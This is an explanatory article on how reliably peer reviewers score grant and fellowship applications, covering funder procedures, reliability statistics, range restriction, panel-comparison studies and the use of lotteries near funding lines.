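# Unreliable peer review in grant and fellowship selection, and the use of lotteries

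## How grants and fellowships are awarded, and what reliability means

In grant peer review, experts judge applications for research money, and funders support the ones the experts rate highest. Fellowship programmes choose people in much the same way. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a literature review reporting that more than 95 per cent of academic medical research funding was awarded through peer review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone invests around 50 billion dollars a year, about four fifths of it through competitive grants.

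Experts who read the same application often score it differently, so an applicant's success can depend on which experts review it. Funders have tried adding reviewers and training them. Some now choose by lottery among applications that their reviewers cannot tell apart in quality.

### From submission to funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public funder of research, uses a fairly typical process, which its *Evaluation procedure* describes for applicants. When a chemist applies, for example, staff check that the proposal meets the formal requirements, that the chemist is eligible and that nothing suggests misconduct. They then look for at least two outside experts, most of them working abroad, who have no ties to the chemist. Each expert works alone, writes a review and grades the proposal from 1 to 9, where 9 is best.

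The proposal next goes to a panel, the group of experts that scores and usually discusses a set of applications. At least two panel members act as referees, who consider how sound the outside reviews are and each recommend a grade in writing. At the meeting, the referees present the proposal, the panel discusses it, and every member votes electronically without seeing anyone else's vote. If a vote is three or more points away from the nearer referee's grade, the chair may ask for an explanation, according to SNSF's *UEP Factsheet*. Panels can set aside clearly weak proposals before this discussion, although as a rule they should discuss at least half.

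The SNSF then turns the votes into a ranking. A plain average would penalise an applicant whose most generous voter had to sit out because of a conflict of interest, so the SNSF uses a statistical model that compares every proposal with every other and adjusts for strict and lenient voters. A committee then compares the ranking with the budget. With 40 proposals and money for ten, the funding line (the place in the ranking where the money runs out) falls between the tenth and the eleventh. The chemist in tenth place gets the grant and the one in eleventh gets a letter explaining the rejection, even if the two were almost level.

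NIH uses a similar process, but 1 is the best score. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores, the panel discusses roughly the better half of the applications, and then every member scores those, including members who wrote no critique. NIH averages the scores into one number. According to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH is continuing to limit most panels to discussing 30–35 per cent of applications, to cope with the more than 35,000 under review for its January 2027 round. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded. NIH staff, rather than the panel, draw up the list of proposed awards, and since November 2025 NIH has told its institutes to stop relying on fixed score cut-offs, known as paylines.

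Other funders decide without a meeting. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Norwegian Foundation Dam, which supports health projects run by non-governmental organisations, handled its calls in 2017 and 2018. An algorithm matched each proposal to three of 24 reviewers, who worked independently. If two of them thought it ineligible, the foundation rejected it. Otherwise the decision depended largely on the average of their overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. The foundation funded 12 per cent of proposals at once, rejected 62 per cent and sent the remaining quarter to three new reviewers. In 2017 the average reviewer completed 75 reviews and was paid 220 kroner for each.

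### Paying for a project or for a person

A project grant pays for a piece of research, and reviewers mostly judge the plan. NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) has them consider whether the work should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place. Reviewers score the importance of the research and the quality of its methods from 1 to 9, but judge only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient.

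A fellowship funds a person, usually early in their career, and the candidate comes first among the criteria. Since January 2025, under NIH's *Changes to the Fellowship Review Criteria*, reviewers have scored the candidate's preparedness and potential, the research training plan, and the commitment to the candidate. They look for evidence of qualities such as creativity, curiosity and drive in personal statements and referees' letters. Under NIH's *Evaluating Fellowship Applications Reviewer Guidance*, they also consider how much the candidate could gain from the training.

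This probably makes fellowship outcomes harder to predict than project outcomes. A funder can compare a finished project with its plan after a few years. A fellowship is meant to support a career, which takes much longer to assess and also depends on supervisors, job markets and luck. Fellowship candidates also have shorter records for reviewers to judge. NIH wants its panels to identify the most promising fellowship candidates consistently, but a panel can be consistent without being good at recognizing promise, and vice versa.

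### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is the degree to which repeated judgments of the same applications agree, whether or not they are right. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast later results, such as citations or performance in a programme. In an invented example of how the two can differ, four reviewers each score the same four fellowship candidates, and years later someone grades how well each candidate has done.

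| Candidate | Later performance | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Reviewer D | Average of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose reviewers A and B agree perfectly, perhaps because both go by the prestige of the candidate's university, but their scores have zero correlation with later performance. Anyone who measured only their agreement would think them excellent judges. Now suppose the scores of reviewers C and D have zero correlation with each other, but their average matches later performance exactly. This can happen when success takes both technical skill and a good choice of research problems, and C scores one while D scores the other.

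C and D are a contrived case, but funders do pick reviewers for complementary expertise, and Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is desirable for that reason. Low agreement alone does not prove that a process is bad. It does limit validity when the disagreement is mostly noise, such as misreadings, moods and private habits of strictness. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* states the textbook rule that validity presupposes reliability. The example is consistent with that rule in one sense, since C and D would presumably each give the same scores again a month later. Hesselberg and colleagues use the comparison of a thermometer, which is still usable if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the explanation.

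Researchers study reliability much more than validity, partly because it is easier to measure. To measure reliability, a funder needs only the scores it already has. To test validity, it needs an agreed measure of success, and Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, point out that success often lies too far in the future, or that people cannot agree on what it is.

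### Putting a number on reliability

The standard model splits each score into two parts: the quality of the application, and an error that takes in everything else, from a reviewer's severity to plain chance. "Quality" here means only the score that a very large number of such reviewers would give on average. It need not be true merit. Single-rater reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between applications:

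r = variance between applications / (variance between applications + error variance)

If the variance between applications in a pool is 0.5 and the error variance is 2.0, then r = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. Applications typically differ from the average by about 0.7 points on the scale, and a reviewer's error is typically about 1.4 points, twice the size of the differences the reviewer is trying to detect. Under this model, r is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same applications.

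The usual statistic for estimating reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which normally falls between 0 (no agreement beyond chance) and 1 (perfect agreement). A value of 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", means that three quarters of the variance in scores comes from differences between the applications. Researchers report the ICC either for a single reviewer's scores or for the average of several reviewers' scores. Averaging raises the figure, so anyone comparing studies has to check which one was reported.

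How much it rises follows from the model. Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves the variance between applications as it was and divides the error variance by k. Rearranged, this gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability R of the average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.2, one reviewer gives a reliability of 0.2, three give 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43, and nine give 1.8 / 2.6 = 0.69. Funders commonly collect two to five written reviews, for a reliability between 0.33 and 0.56. Reaching 0.75 would take twelve.

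Under the same model, reliability limits validity, the correlation between the average score and later results. This correlation cannot exceed the square root of R, even if the quality that reviewers collectively perceive matches later results perfectly. In this example, the maximum is 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.65 for three and 0.83 for nine. Any gap between what reviewers value and what later turns out well lowers the correlation further.

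All of this depends on reviewers making their errors independently. The errors of panel members who have just heard the same two referees are not independent, so twenty votes cast after a discussion provide less information than twenty separate readings. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that scores can converge after discussion without any gain in information, because members defer to authority or anchor on an early opinion.

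### Range restriction

Range restriction is the weakening of a measured correlation when a study covers only similar cases, which in grant review usually means the selected applications. For example, if two people lift parcels weighing from one to thirty kilograms and guess each weight, their guesses will correlate strongly. If every parcel weighs between ten and eleven kilograms, their guesses will hardly correlate, although both people are just as good at guessing.

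The effect is large. In the pool above, r was 0.2. If quality follows a bell curve and a researcher can study only the best quarter of the applications, the variance between applications drops from 0.5 to about 0.12, the error variance stays at 2.0, and r falls to about 0.06. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed with real scores from NIH and another US review body that estimates can fall to zero when the analyst keeps only the top-rated applications, even though reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range. They conclude that a zero from such a sample is no evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

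A narrow spread of scores can make the ICC misleading even when nobody has removed any applications. Hesselberg and colleagues compared four Norwegian funders in 2026. Foundation Dam's reviewers differed from one another by the fewest points, but its single-rater ICC was the lowest. Its scores had the narrowest spread, and the small variation between applications lowered the ICC.

Studies of predictive validity are more limited, because a funder seldom learns what rejected applicants would have done with the money. Researchers can correlate scores with results only among funded applicants, whose applications were already similar. Even if the correlation in that group is weak, reviewers may have been good at rejecting hopeless applications.

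The narrow range has practical consequences at the funding line, though. Applications just above and just below the line are close in quality almost by definition, and they are the ones whose outcome is in doubt. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* that agreement is low particularly for proposals near the line.

### Why some funders draw lots

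In a partial lottery, expert review decides who may win and chance decides among some of those. According to the SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, the SNSF has been able to draw lots since 2021 when the funding line runs through a group of proposals that the ranking cannot clearly separate. With reliability as low as in the worked example, the order within such a group depends heavily on which reviewers the proposals happened to get, so chance affects the order even without a draw.

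NIH has responded to the same weakness differently. In August 2026 it described peer review scores as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability" and proposed to stop releasing each application's final overall score and percentile. Applicants and NIH staff would instead learn whether the application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". They would still receive the written critiques, with the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria, and a summary of any panel discussion. Staff would then choose applications with the institutes' priorities in mind. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may fail to distinguish two closely ranked applications but still reflect a real difference between one near the top and one near the bottom. The arithmetic suggests the same, and the Swiss arrangement is consistent with it, since reviewers still do the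 coarse sorting and a draw decides only between closely ranked applications.

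## How far reviewers agree, and how often another panel would choose differently

Researchers usually find single-rater reliability between about 0.2 and 0.4 when they measure it across a funder's whole range of applications. Averaging the three to five reviews a funder usually collects raises reliability to roughly 0.5 to 0.65. At that level, a second group of reviewers would make the same decision about most applications, but where money is scarce, this is largely because both groups would reject most of them. The second group would still replace a large share of the winners.

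### Repeating reviews at the National Science Foundation

In the classic experiment, published in 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers rate 150 recent proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large government funder of basic research, using NSF's own postal procedure. The sample included 25 proposals that NSF had funded and 25 it had rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, says each proposal had close to four reviewers in each round.

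The old and new average ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, depending on the field. Cole and colleagues ranked the 50 proposals in each field by the old averages and again by the new ones, and found that a quarter landed in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its author and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". Random rankings would have put half of the proposals in different halves, so a quarter is midway between chance and perfect agreement.

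Harnad thought the count of reversals dramatised an ordinary result, because it adds nothing to the correlations. The arithmetic supports this, since correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 would put 27 to 30 per cent of proposals in opposite halves if both sets of averages follow bell curves. Harnad also pointed out that NSF staff never had to pick half of a specially assembled set. In 1975 they funded 36 to 41 per cent of new proposals in these fields, and they read the reviewers' comments as well as the ratings. The experiment measured how stable the ratings were, so any conclusion about NSF's actual decisions is an inference. Harnad's objections do not show that the ratings were more stable than the experiment found.

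Harnad also objected that Cole and colleagues treated disagreement as randomness, when scientists can have good reasons to disagree. Jonathan Cole seems to have agreed. *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* (Garfield, 1993) quotes him on the "well-considered variance in opinions among equally qualified reviewers". The distinction matters little to applicants, who lose the grant whether they happened to get a careless reviewer or a thoughtful one with other priorities. Garfield also reports that reviewers agreed no better in physics than in the social sciences, which surprised many.

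Cicchetti (1991) reanalysed the individual ratings in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*. Each field had three sets of ratings, because Cole and colleagues had also sent reviewers copies without the applicants' names. Cicchetti calculated a single-rater reliability of 0.36 or 0.37 in economics and 0.32 to 0.34 in solid-state physics. In chemical dynamics it ranged from 0.18 for the anonymous copies to 0.32. The average ratings of about four reviewers therefore had reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.68, which fits the correlations Cole and colleagues observed.

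### Larger samples from Australia, Austria and Norway

Most later researchers have used scores that funders had already collected. This gives them many more applications to study, but no second decision to compare with the first.

Jayasinghe and colleagues studied peer reviews for the large grants of the Australian Research Council, a government funder of university research. They found a single-rater reliability of 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in science, according to Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) concluded from 10,023 of the council's ratings that chance had played a substantial part in who got funded.

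The Australian figures probably understate how well reviewers can tell applications apart. As Erosheva and colleagues note, the council had already dropped the 22 per cent it judged weakest before it asked outside reviewers for scores. If these were exactly the weakest applications, a reliability of 0.20 among the rest would correspond to about 0.31 in the full pool, under the bell-curve model from the previous section. The council must have made some mistakes, so the real correction is smaller. Erosheva and colleagues also list other analyses of the remaining 2,331 applications, which give reliabilities of 0.15 and 0.17.

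Mutz and colleagues analysed 23,414 ratings of a full range of proposals. The 8,329 proposals were nearly all the applications for stand-alone projects that the Austrian Science Fund handled between 1999 and 2009. The reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.26. The fund collected an average of 2.8 reviews per proposal, which raised the reliability of the mean rating to 0.50.

Single-rater reliability varied by field, from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. The humanities figure seems to be higher mainly because the proposals differed more, rather than because humanities scholars share clearer standards. On the fund's 100-point scale, Mutz and colleagues estimated the variance between proposals at about 81 in the humanities and 36 in the natural sciences. In the social sciences it was nearly as high, at 71, but reviewers disagreed so much more than in the humanities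 that reliability was only 0.21.

The largest dataset comes from Norway. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews that four funders commissioned between 2013 and 2024. They had fixed their questions and methods beforehand in a published plan, *Registered report protocol*. After exclusions, they analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications, most of them from the Research Council of Norway. Across the four funders, single-rater reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

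On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score differed from the mean for the same application by an average of 0.57 points. The scores had a standard deviation of only 1.08, so a difference of half a point could move an application past many others.

### The study that found no agreement

Pier and colleagues (2018) reported no agreement among NIH reviewers. They had 43 reviewers follow NIH's procedure to assess 25 real applications for the R01, NIH's standard research project grant, and collected 83 ratings. They estimated single-rater reliability at zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The reviewers' written critiques did not agree either. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a rating, so two who listed similar numbers of each could give quite different scores. Pier and colleagues wrote that the outcome seemed to depend more on the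 reviewer than on the research.

However, all 25 applications were strong. NIH had funded them all, some only after revision, and Erosheva and colleagues place them in roughly the top 18 per cent. Because of this range restriction, the study did not test whether reviewers could tell a good application from a bad one. Pier and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether their result would hold for a full pool of applications, but other writers have cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

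Erosheva and colleagues answered with scores from two full pools. One was a sample of 2,076 NIH R01 applications from 2014 to 2016, most with three reviewers. The other was a set of 72 biomedical applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for funders, had sent to three reviewers each. Single-rater reliability was 0.34 at NIH (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.37) and 0.37 at AIBS (0.22 to 0.52). Averaging three reviewers' scores raised reliability to 0.61 at NIH and 0.64 at AIBS. Reviewers gave all these scores before any panel discussion.

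In both pools the estimate fell to zero once they had removed about the lowest-rated 30 per cent of applications.

With only three reviewers per application, average scores will differ somewhat by luck even if all the applications are equally good. To estimate how much the applications differ in quality, researchers usually subtract the spread expected from luck from the spread in the data, and treat a negative result as zero. Erosheva and colleagues showed that this method can easily give an estimate of zero even when the applications do differ in quality.

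Their objection is right in principle, but the demonstration with the top-rated applications exaggerates the effect. They selected those applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, and some applications were near the top because they had drawn generous reviewers. Selecting on average scores narrows the differences between applications but not the disagreement among each application's reviewers, so the estimated reliability is bound to fall sharply. Under the bell-curve model, new reviewers reading NIH's top-rated 70 per cent would have a higher single-rater reliability, of about 0.26.

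Pier and colleagues used new reviewers, so we can estimate roughly what reliability they should have found. If an infallible panel had picked the best 18 per cent of a pool with a reliability of 0.34, new reviewers' scores for those applications would have a reliability of about 0.10, which is inside the interval that Pier and colleagues reported. If the panel was only as reliable as an average of three NIH reviewers, it would have picked a more mixed set, and the expected reliability would be about 0.21, which is outside the interval. Range restriction therefore explains much of the zero reliability they found, and may explain all of it if the best applications are more alike than a bell curve implies. The study is poor evidence about NIH review as a whole, but it suggests that reviewers can barely rank applications that are all good enough to fund.

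The table collects the estimates from written reviews. Only the Australian figures and the last row come from pools without the weaker applications.

| Funder | Applications | Single-rater reliability | Reliability of the average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, three fields | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | Cicchetti |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.44–0.46 | Erosheva and colleagues; Mutz and colleagues |
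| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| NIH, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| AIBS, full range | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH, funded applications only | 25 | 0 | 0 | Pier and colleagues (2018) |

Researchers describe similar levels of reliability differently. Reliability at all four Norwegian funders is below the 0.75 that Hesselberg and colleagues require for "good". Erosheva and colleagues use Cicchetti's scale, on which 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and conclude that NIH reviewers agree well. The Norwegian Cancer Society's 0.65 would also be good on that scale.

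### From scores to funding decisions

Applicants care more about whether different reviewers would have funded them than about a reliability of 0.5. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how often decisions would have changed at the National Health and Medical Research Council of Australia. In 2009 the council's 45 panels, each with seven to 13 members, scored 2,705 ordinary project applications, and the council funded 620 (23 per cent).

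Graves and colleagues simulated slightly different panels by resampling. For each application, they drew scores at random from those its panel members had given, putting each score back before the next draw. A simulated panel of nine could therefore count one member's score three times and leave out two members' scores. They ranked the applications again using the simulated scores, repeated this many times, and recorded each application's highest and lowest rank.

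Only 255 applications, 9 per cent of the total, stayed above the funding line every time. Another 1,662, or 61 per cent, never reached it. The remaining 788 were sometimes above and sometimes below. Of the 620 applications the council had actually funded, 59 per cent fell below the line at least once. Of those it had rejected, about one in five rose above it at least once.

The 59 per cent includes applications that dropped below the funding line in only one simulated panel as well as those that did so in half of them. It is therefore not the probability that a winner would lose, and it makes the decisions look less stable than they were.

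In another respect, the method makes panels' decisions look too stable. It resamples the scores of people who sat in the same room and heard the same two spokespersons present each application. In the most stable panel, every member gave the same score to six applications, so those six won funding in every resample, although another panel might have scored them lower. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ by more than their simulation showed. Even so, some panels' results varied widely. In the least stable panel, only one application always won funding, and another ranged from fifth place to last.

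Graves and colleagues also cite an analysis of NIH scores in which correcting for reviewers' biases and uncertainty changed a quarter of the funded pool.

### Giving two panels the same applications

A few researchers have come closer to the experiment that Graves and colleagues wanted. Mayo and colleagues (2006) had 32 applications to the research institute of the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal assessed both by a traditional committee of 11 and by pairs of independent readers, each pair made up of one committee member and one specialist in the subject. Graves and colleagues describe the agreement as poor and the role of chance as considerable.

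Hodgson (1997) compared two similar review processes on 248 proposals. Agreement was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose to 0.44 when Hodgson sorted the proposals only into clearly fundable and not clearly fundable. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) gave 65 proposals to two panels and found that each panel's consensus gave much the same results as averaging its members' individual scores.

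Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) report in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* that independent panels agreed on 65 to 83 per cent of decisions in four studies, including those of Cole, Hodgson and Fogelholm.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the success rate. If two panels each fund one application in five at random, they will still agree on 68 per cent of applications, because both reject most of them. The next table shows the expected results for two independent panels whose average scores have a reliability of 0.5, assuming normally distributed scores. That is about the reliability achieved by the Austrian Science Fund and two of the Norwegian funders.

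| Share of applications funded | Same decision, if both panels choose at random | Same decision, at reliability 0.5 | First panel's winners who win again, at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 86% | 32% |
| 20% | 68% | 77% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If a programme funds one applicant in five, the two panels would agree on 77 per cent of decisions, well inside the range that Bieri and colleagues give. But the second panel would reject more than half of the applicants the first had chosen. If the programme funds one in ten, the second panel would reject about two thirds of them. Bartoš and Martinková study a related question, the lowest false positive rate that a selection can have at a given reliability, where a false positive is someone selected although better candidates were available.

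Pier (2017) recruited experienced NIH reviewers for four panels constructed for the study, each of which discussed and scored the same applications. Discussion increased agreement among the members of each panel but reduced agreement between the panels.

Other researchers have found that meetings change few outcomes. According to Bieri and colleagues, Obrecht and colleagues put the share at 11 per cent of applications and Carpenter and colleagues at about 10 per cent. The effect on winners also depends on the success rate. If a funder supports one application in five and a meeting changes the outcome for 10 per cent of all applications, half of those will gain funding and half will lose it, so the meeting will replace a quarter of the winners.

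### A fellowship call decided in two ways

Almost all of this evidence concerns project grants, but Bieri and colleagues studied fellowships at the SNSF. Its Postdoc.Mobility scheme pays researchers who have recently finished a doctorate to work abroad for up to two years. The SNSF funded 72 of the 134 applications to the August 2019 call. Ten of the 134 came from fellows who wanted a grant to return to Switzerland.

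In the official procedure, two panel members scored each application from 1 to 6. The best went straight to funding and the worst to rejection, unless a panel member asked for a discussion. The panels met to discuss the 67 in between. If they could not choose between applications near the funding line, they could draw lots. They did this for eight applicants, four of whom won.

Bieri and colleagues compared this procedure with a simplified one that had no meeting. They asked one more expert, from outside the panel, to score each application, then averaged the three scores and selected the top 72, using a simulated draw to break ties at the cutoff. The two procedures gave the same result for 80.6 per cent of applications, with a confidence interval from 73.9 to 87.3. Two random selections of this size would have matched on about 50 per cent. Under the simplified procedure, 13 of the 72 fellows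 would have lost their places to other applicants.

Nearly all the changes were in the middle group. There the two procedures agreed on only 64 per cent of applications, compared with the 50 per cent again expected by chance. Of the 35 people who won a fellowship after a panel discussion, 12 would have been rejected under the simplified procedure. Agreement ranged from 74 per cent in the social sciences to 90 per cent in medicine, but each panel had so few applications that the difference could easily be due to chance.

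Bieri and colleagues call the overall agreement remarkable next to the 65 to 83 per cent between independent panels. But the comparison favours their simplified procedure, because two of its three reviewers had also taken part in the official one. When they left out the third, an outside expert, agreement rose to 86.6 per cent overall and 73 per cent in the middle group. Adding one independent person had therefore lowered it by six points, and three new reviewers would presumably have lowered it further.

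Some of the remaining disagreement had little to do with judging quality. The simplified procedure entered 19 applicants in a simulated draw, and a draw will differ from a panel's decision about half the time. The panels funded 29 of the 48 women, compared with 27 under the simplified procedure with three reviewers and 25 with two. Bieri and colleagues think panel members may also have taken gender into account, since the SNSF is committed to promoting women in research.

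Dropping meetings appealed to the SNSF on practical grounds because it would have saved about 91,000 dollars, or 55 per cent of its evaluation spending, and 31 hours of meeting time over the two calls of 2019.

### Clear rejections and clear winners

Reviewers agree most about applications that are clearly too weak to fund. Of the 30 Postdoc.Mobility applications that the SNSF had rejected without discussion, the simplified procedure would have funded one. The two procedures shared reviewers, which inflates the agreement, but other studies support the finding. Bieri and colleagues report that Vener and colleagues examined NIH's practice of setting aside weak applications before the meeting and found very little risk of discarding a competitive one. In the Australian simulation, 80 per cent of the applications that the council had rejected were never funded.

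Cicchetti claims that grant reviewers agree much more readily on which proposals to reject than on which have merit. Part of this difference would appear even if reviewers chose at random. If two reviewers each rejected 70 per cent of proposals at random, the second would, on average, reject 70 per cent of the proposals that the first rejected but accept only 30 per cent of those that the first accepted.

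The scores that Erosheva and colleagues analysed are better evidence, because reliability already allows for chance. When they started with the lowest-rated applications and added better ones, the reliability estimate began to rise once they had included 40 to 45 per cent of the pool. When they started from the top, it began to rise only at about 70 per cent. Reviewers apparently see larger differences among weak applications than among strong ones. Selecting applications by the same scores used to estimate reliability affects both estimates, but it should affect the comparison between them less.

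The evidence that reviewers agree on the very best applications is weaker. The simplified procedure would have funded 36 of the 37 Postdoc.Mobility applications that the SNSF funded without discussion, but the two procedures again had two reviewers in common. The 255 Australian applications that won every time make up only 41 per cent of that year's grants. At some funders, reviewers may agree more about the best applications than the worst. According to Cicchetti, data from Wiener and colleagues' (1977) study of American Heart Association grant reviews suggest that reviewers agreed most about the applications with the highest grades and least about those with the lowest.

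## Why reviewers disagree

Two reviewers may score the same application differently because one marks more strictly, they care about different criteria, one knows the field better, or one of them would have given a different score on another day. These causes often occur together, but each produces a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | Trace in the scores | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | All of one reviewer's scores are lower or higher than other people's | Compare reviewers' averages over many applications |
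| Different weights on the criteria | Reviewers see the same strengths and weaknesses but give different overall scores | Compare the scores for each criterion with the overall scores |
| Different knowledge of the field | Specialists' scores differ from outsiders' scores | Compare the scores with what each reviewer has published |
| Inconsistency within one reviewer | A reviewer later gives the same application another score | Have reviewers score some applications twice |

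### Correcting for severity

In this invented example, three reviewers score the same four applications out of 10. We correct for how harshly each reviewer scores by subtracting that reviewer's average from their scores and adding the overall average, which is 6.

| Application | A | B | C | Average | A corrected | B corrected | C corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
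| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer's average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After the correction, the reviewers agree completely about application 4, and single-rater reliability rises from 0.36 to 0.46. They still disagree about application 1, which A and B rank first of the four and C ranks third. Application 3 looked uncontroversial before the correction, but a 6 is a poor score from A and a good one from C.

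Each application's average stays the same, because every reviewer read all four. Severity matters when applicants have different reviewers. If only A had read application 4 and only C had read application 1, application 4 would have won by 5 to 4. With corrected scores, application 1 would have won by 5 to 4. The SNSF's ranking model makes this kind of adjustment, but it needs a good estimate of each reviewer's severity, and a reviewer who gives three low scores may just have been assigned three weak applications.

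Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, that lets us estimate how much reviewers' strictness matters. A US medical school was offering small grants for research on endocrine disease, and each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals from a pool of 150 without knowing who had written them. Because the proposals were assigned at random, a reviewer with a low average score was probably strict.

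Differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19 per cent. Adjusted for chance, these figures are about 20 and 13 per cent. Correcting perfectly for how severely each reviewer scores would therefore raise single-rater reliability only from about 0.20 to less than 0.25, because most of the disagreement had other causes.

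Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found that reviewers who listed similar numbers of weaknesses gave different scores, so some reviewers seem harsher than others. Pier told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned weaknesses into scores. But a count of weaknesses treats a fatal flaw and a minor one as equal, and a reviewer who scored an application harshly for two weaknesses may have thought those two especially serious. Correcting the scores also could not remove the disagreement between the written critiques.

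Discussion raised agreement within Pier's four mock panels but lowered it between them, perhaps because each panel developed its own sense of what a 2 or a 3 meant. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report that the members spent a total of 31 minutes talking about how to score. Scores converged most in the panels that spent longest on this, although four panels are too few to prove much.

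### Different weights on the criteria

Two reviewers can agree that an application has an important question and a doubtful method, yet score it differently. One gives it a high score for the question and the other a low score for the method. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this problem commensuration, the conversion of unlike qualities into one number. Lee (2015) argues in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* that it can also bias funding when reviewers systematically put some criteria ahead of others.

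Reviewers seem to differ in how they weigh risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two invented summaries of the kind that a lead reviewer presents to an NIH panel. One described a proposal without weaknesses, and the other described one with a risky plan, a risky choice of investigator, or both. Most reviewers gave the risky proposal a worse score: 65 per cent when only the investigator was a risk, 79 per cent when only the plan was, and 88 per cent when both were. They disagreed far more about how much worse the score should be, and scores varied more for the riskier summaries.

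The scale may explain some of that dispersion. The proposal without weaknesses scored close to 1, the best possible score, so reviewers had little room to differ. Gallo and Schmaling also report an ICC of 0.15 as a sign of low agreement, but it appears to measure how consistently each reviewer was strict or lenient across the two summaries. If so, it is not comparable with the reliabilities in the previous section.

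Gallo and Schmaling found that reviewers who scored one summary generously tended to score the other generously too, but they could not predict which reviewers would be harsh. Neither a personality measure used as a stand-in for risk tolerance nor reviewers' own ratings of their leniency predicted overall scores. Funders are therefore unlikely to identify strict reviewers by asking them how lenient they are.

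The weights reviewers give to separate criteria are also hard to measure from their scores for those criteria. Reviewers gave the research environment worse scores in the risky summaries, although its description was the same in all of them. Their overall impression apparently influenced their scores for individual criteria. If reviewers adjust these scores to match their overall impression, their weights will look more alike than they are.

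### Different knowledge of the field

Boudreau and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study how reviewers' knowledge affects their scores. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own publications. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower, out of 10, than those whose work was furthest from it.

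Boudreau and colleagues found no difference in how widely specialists' and outsiders' scores varied, although outsiders' scores might be expected to vary more because outsiders have to guess more. They think specialists notice more faults and therefore give lower scores. An applicant who happens to get three specialists could then lose to an equally good applicant who gets three outsiders.

When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores, the proposals moved by an average of 32 places. Some of this movement would probably occur with any small group of reviewers, because a ranking based on a few scores is noisier than one based on many.

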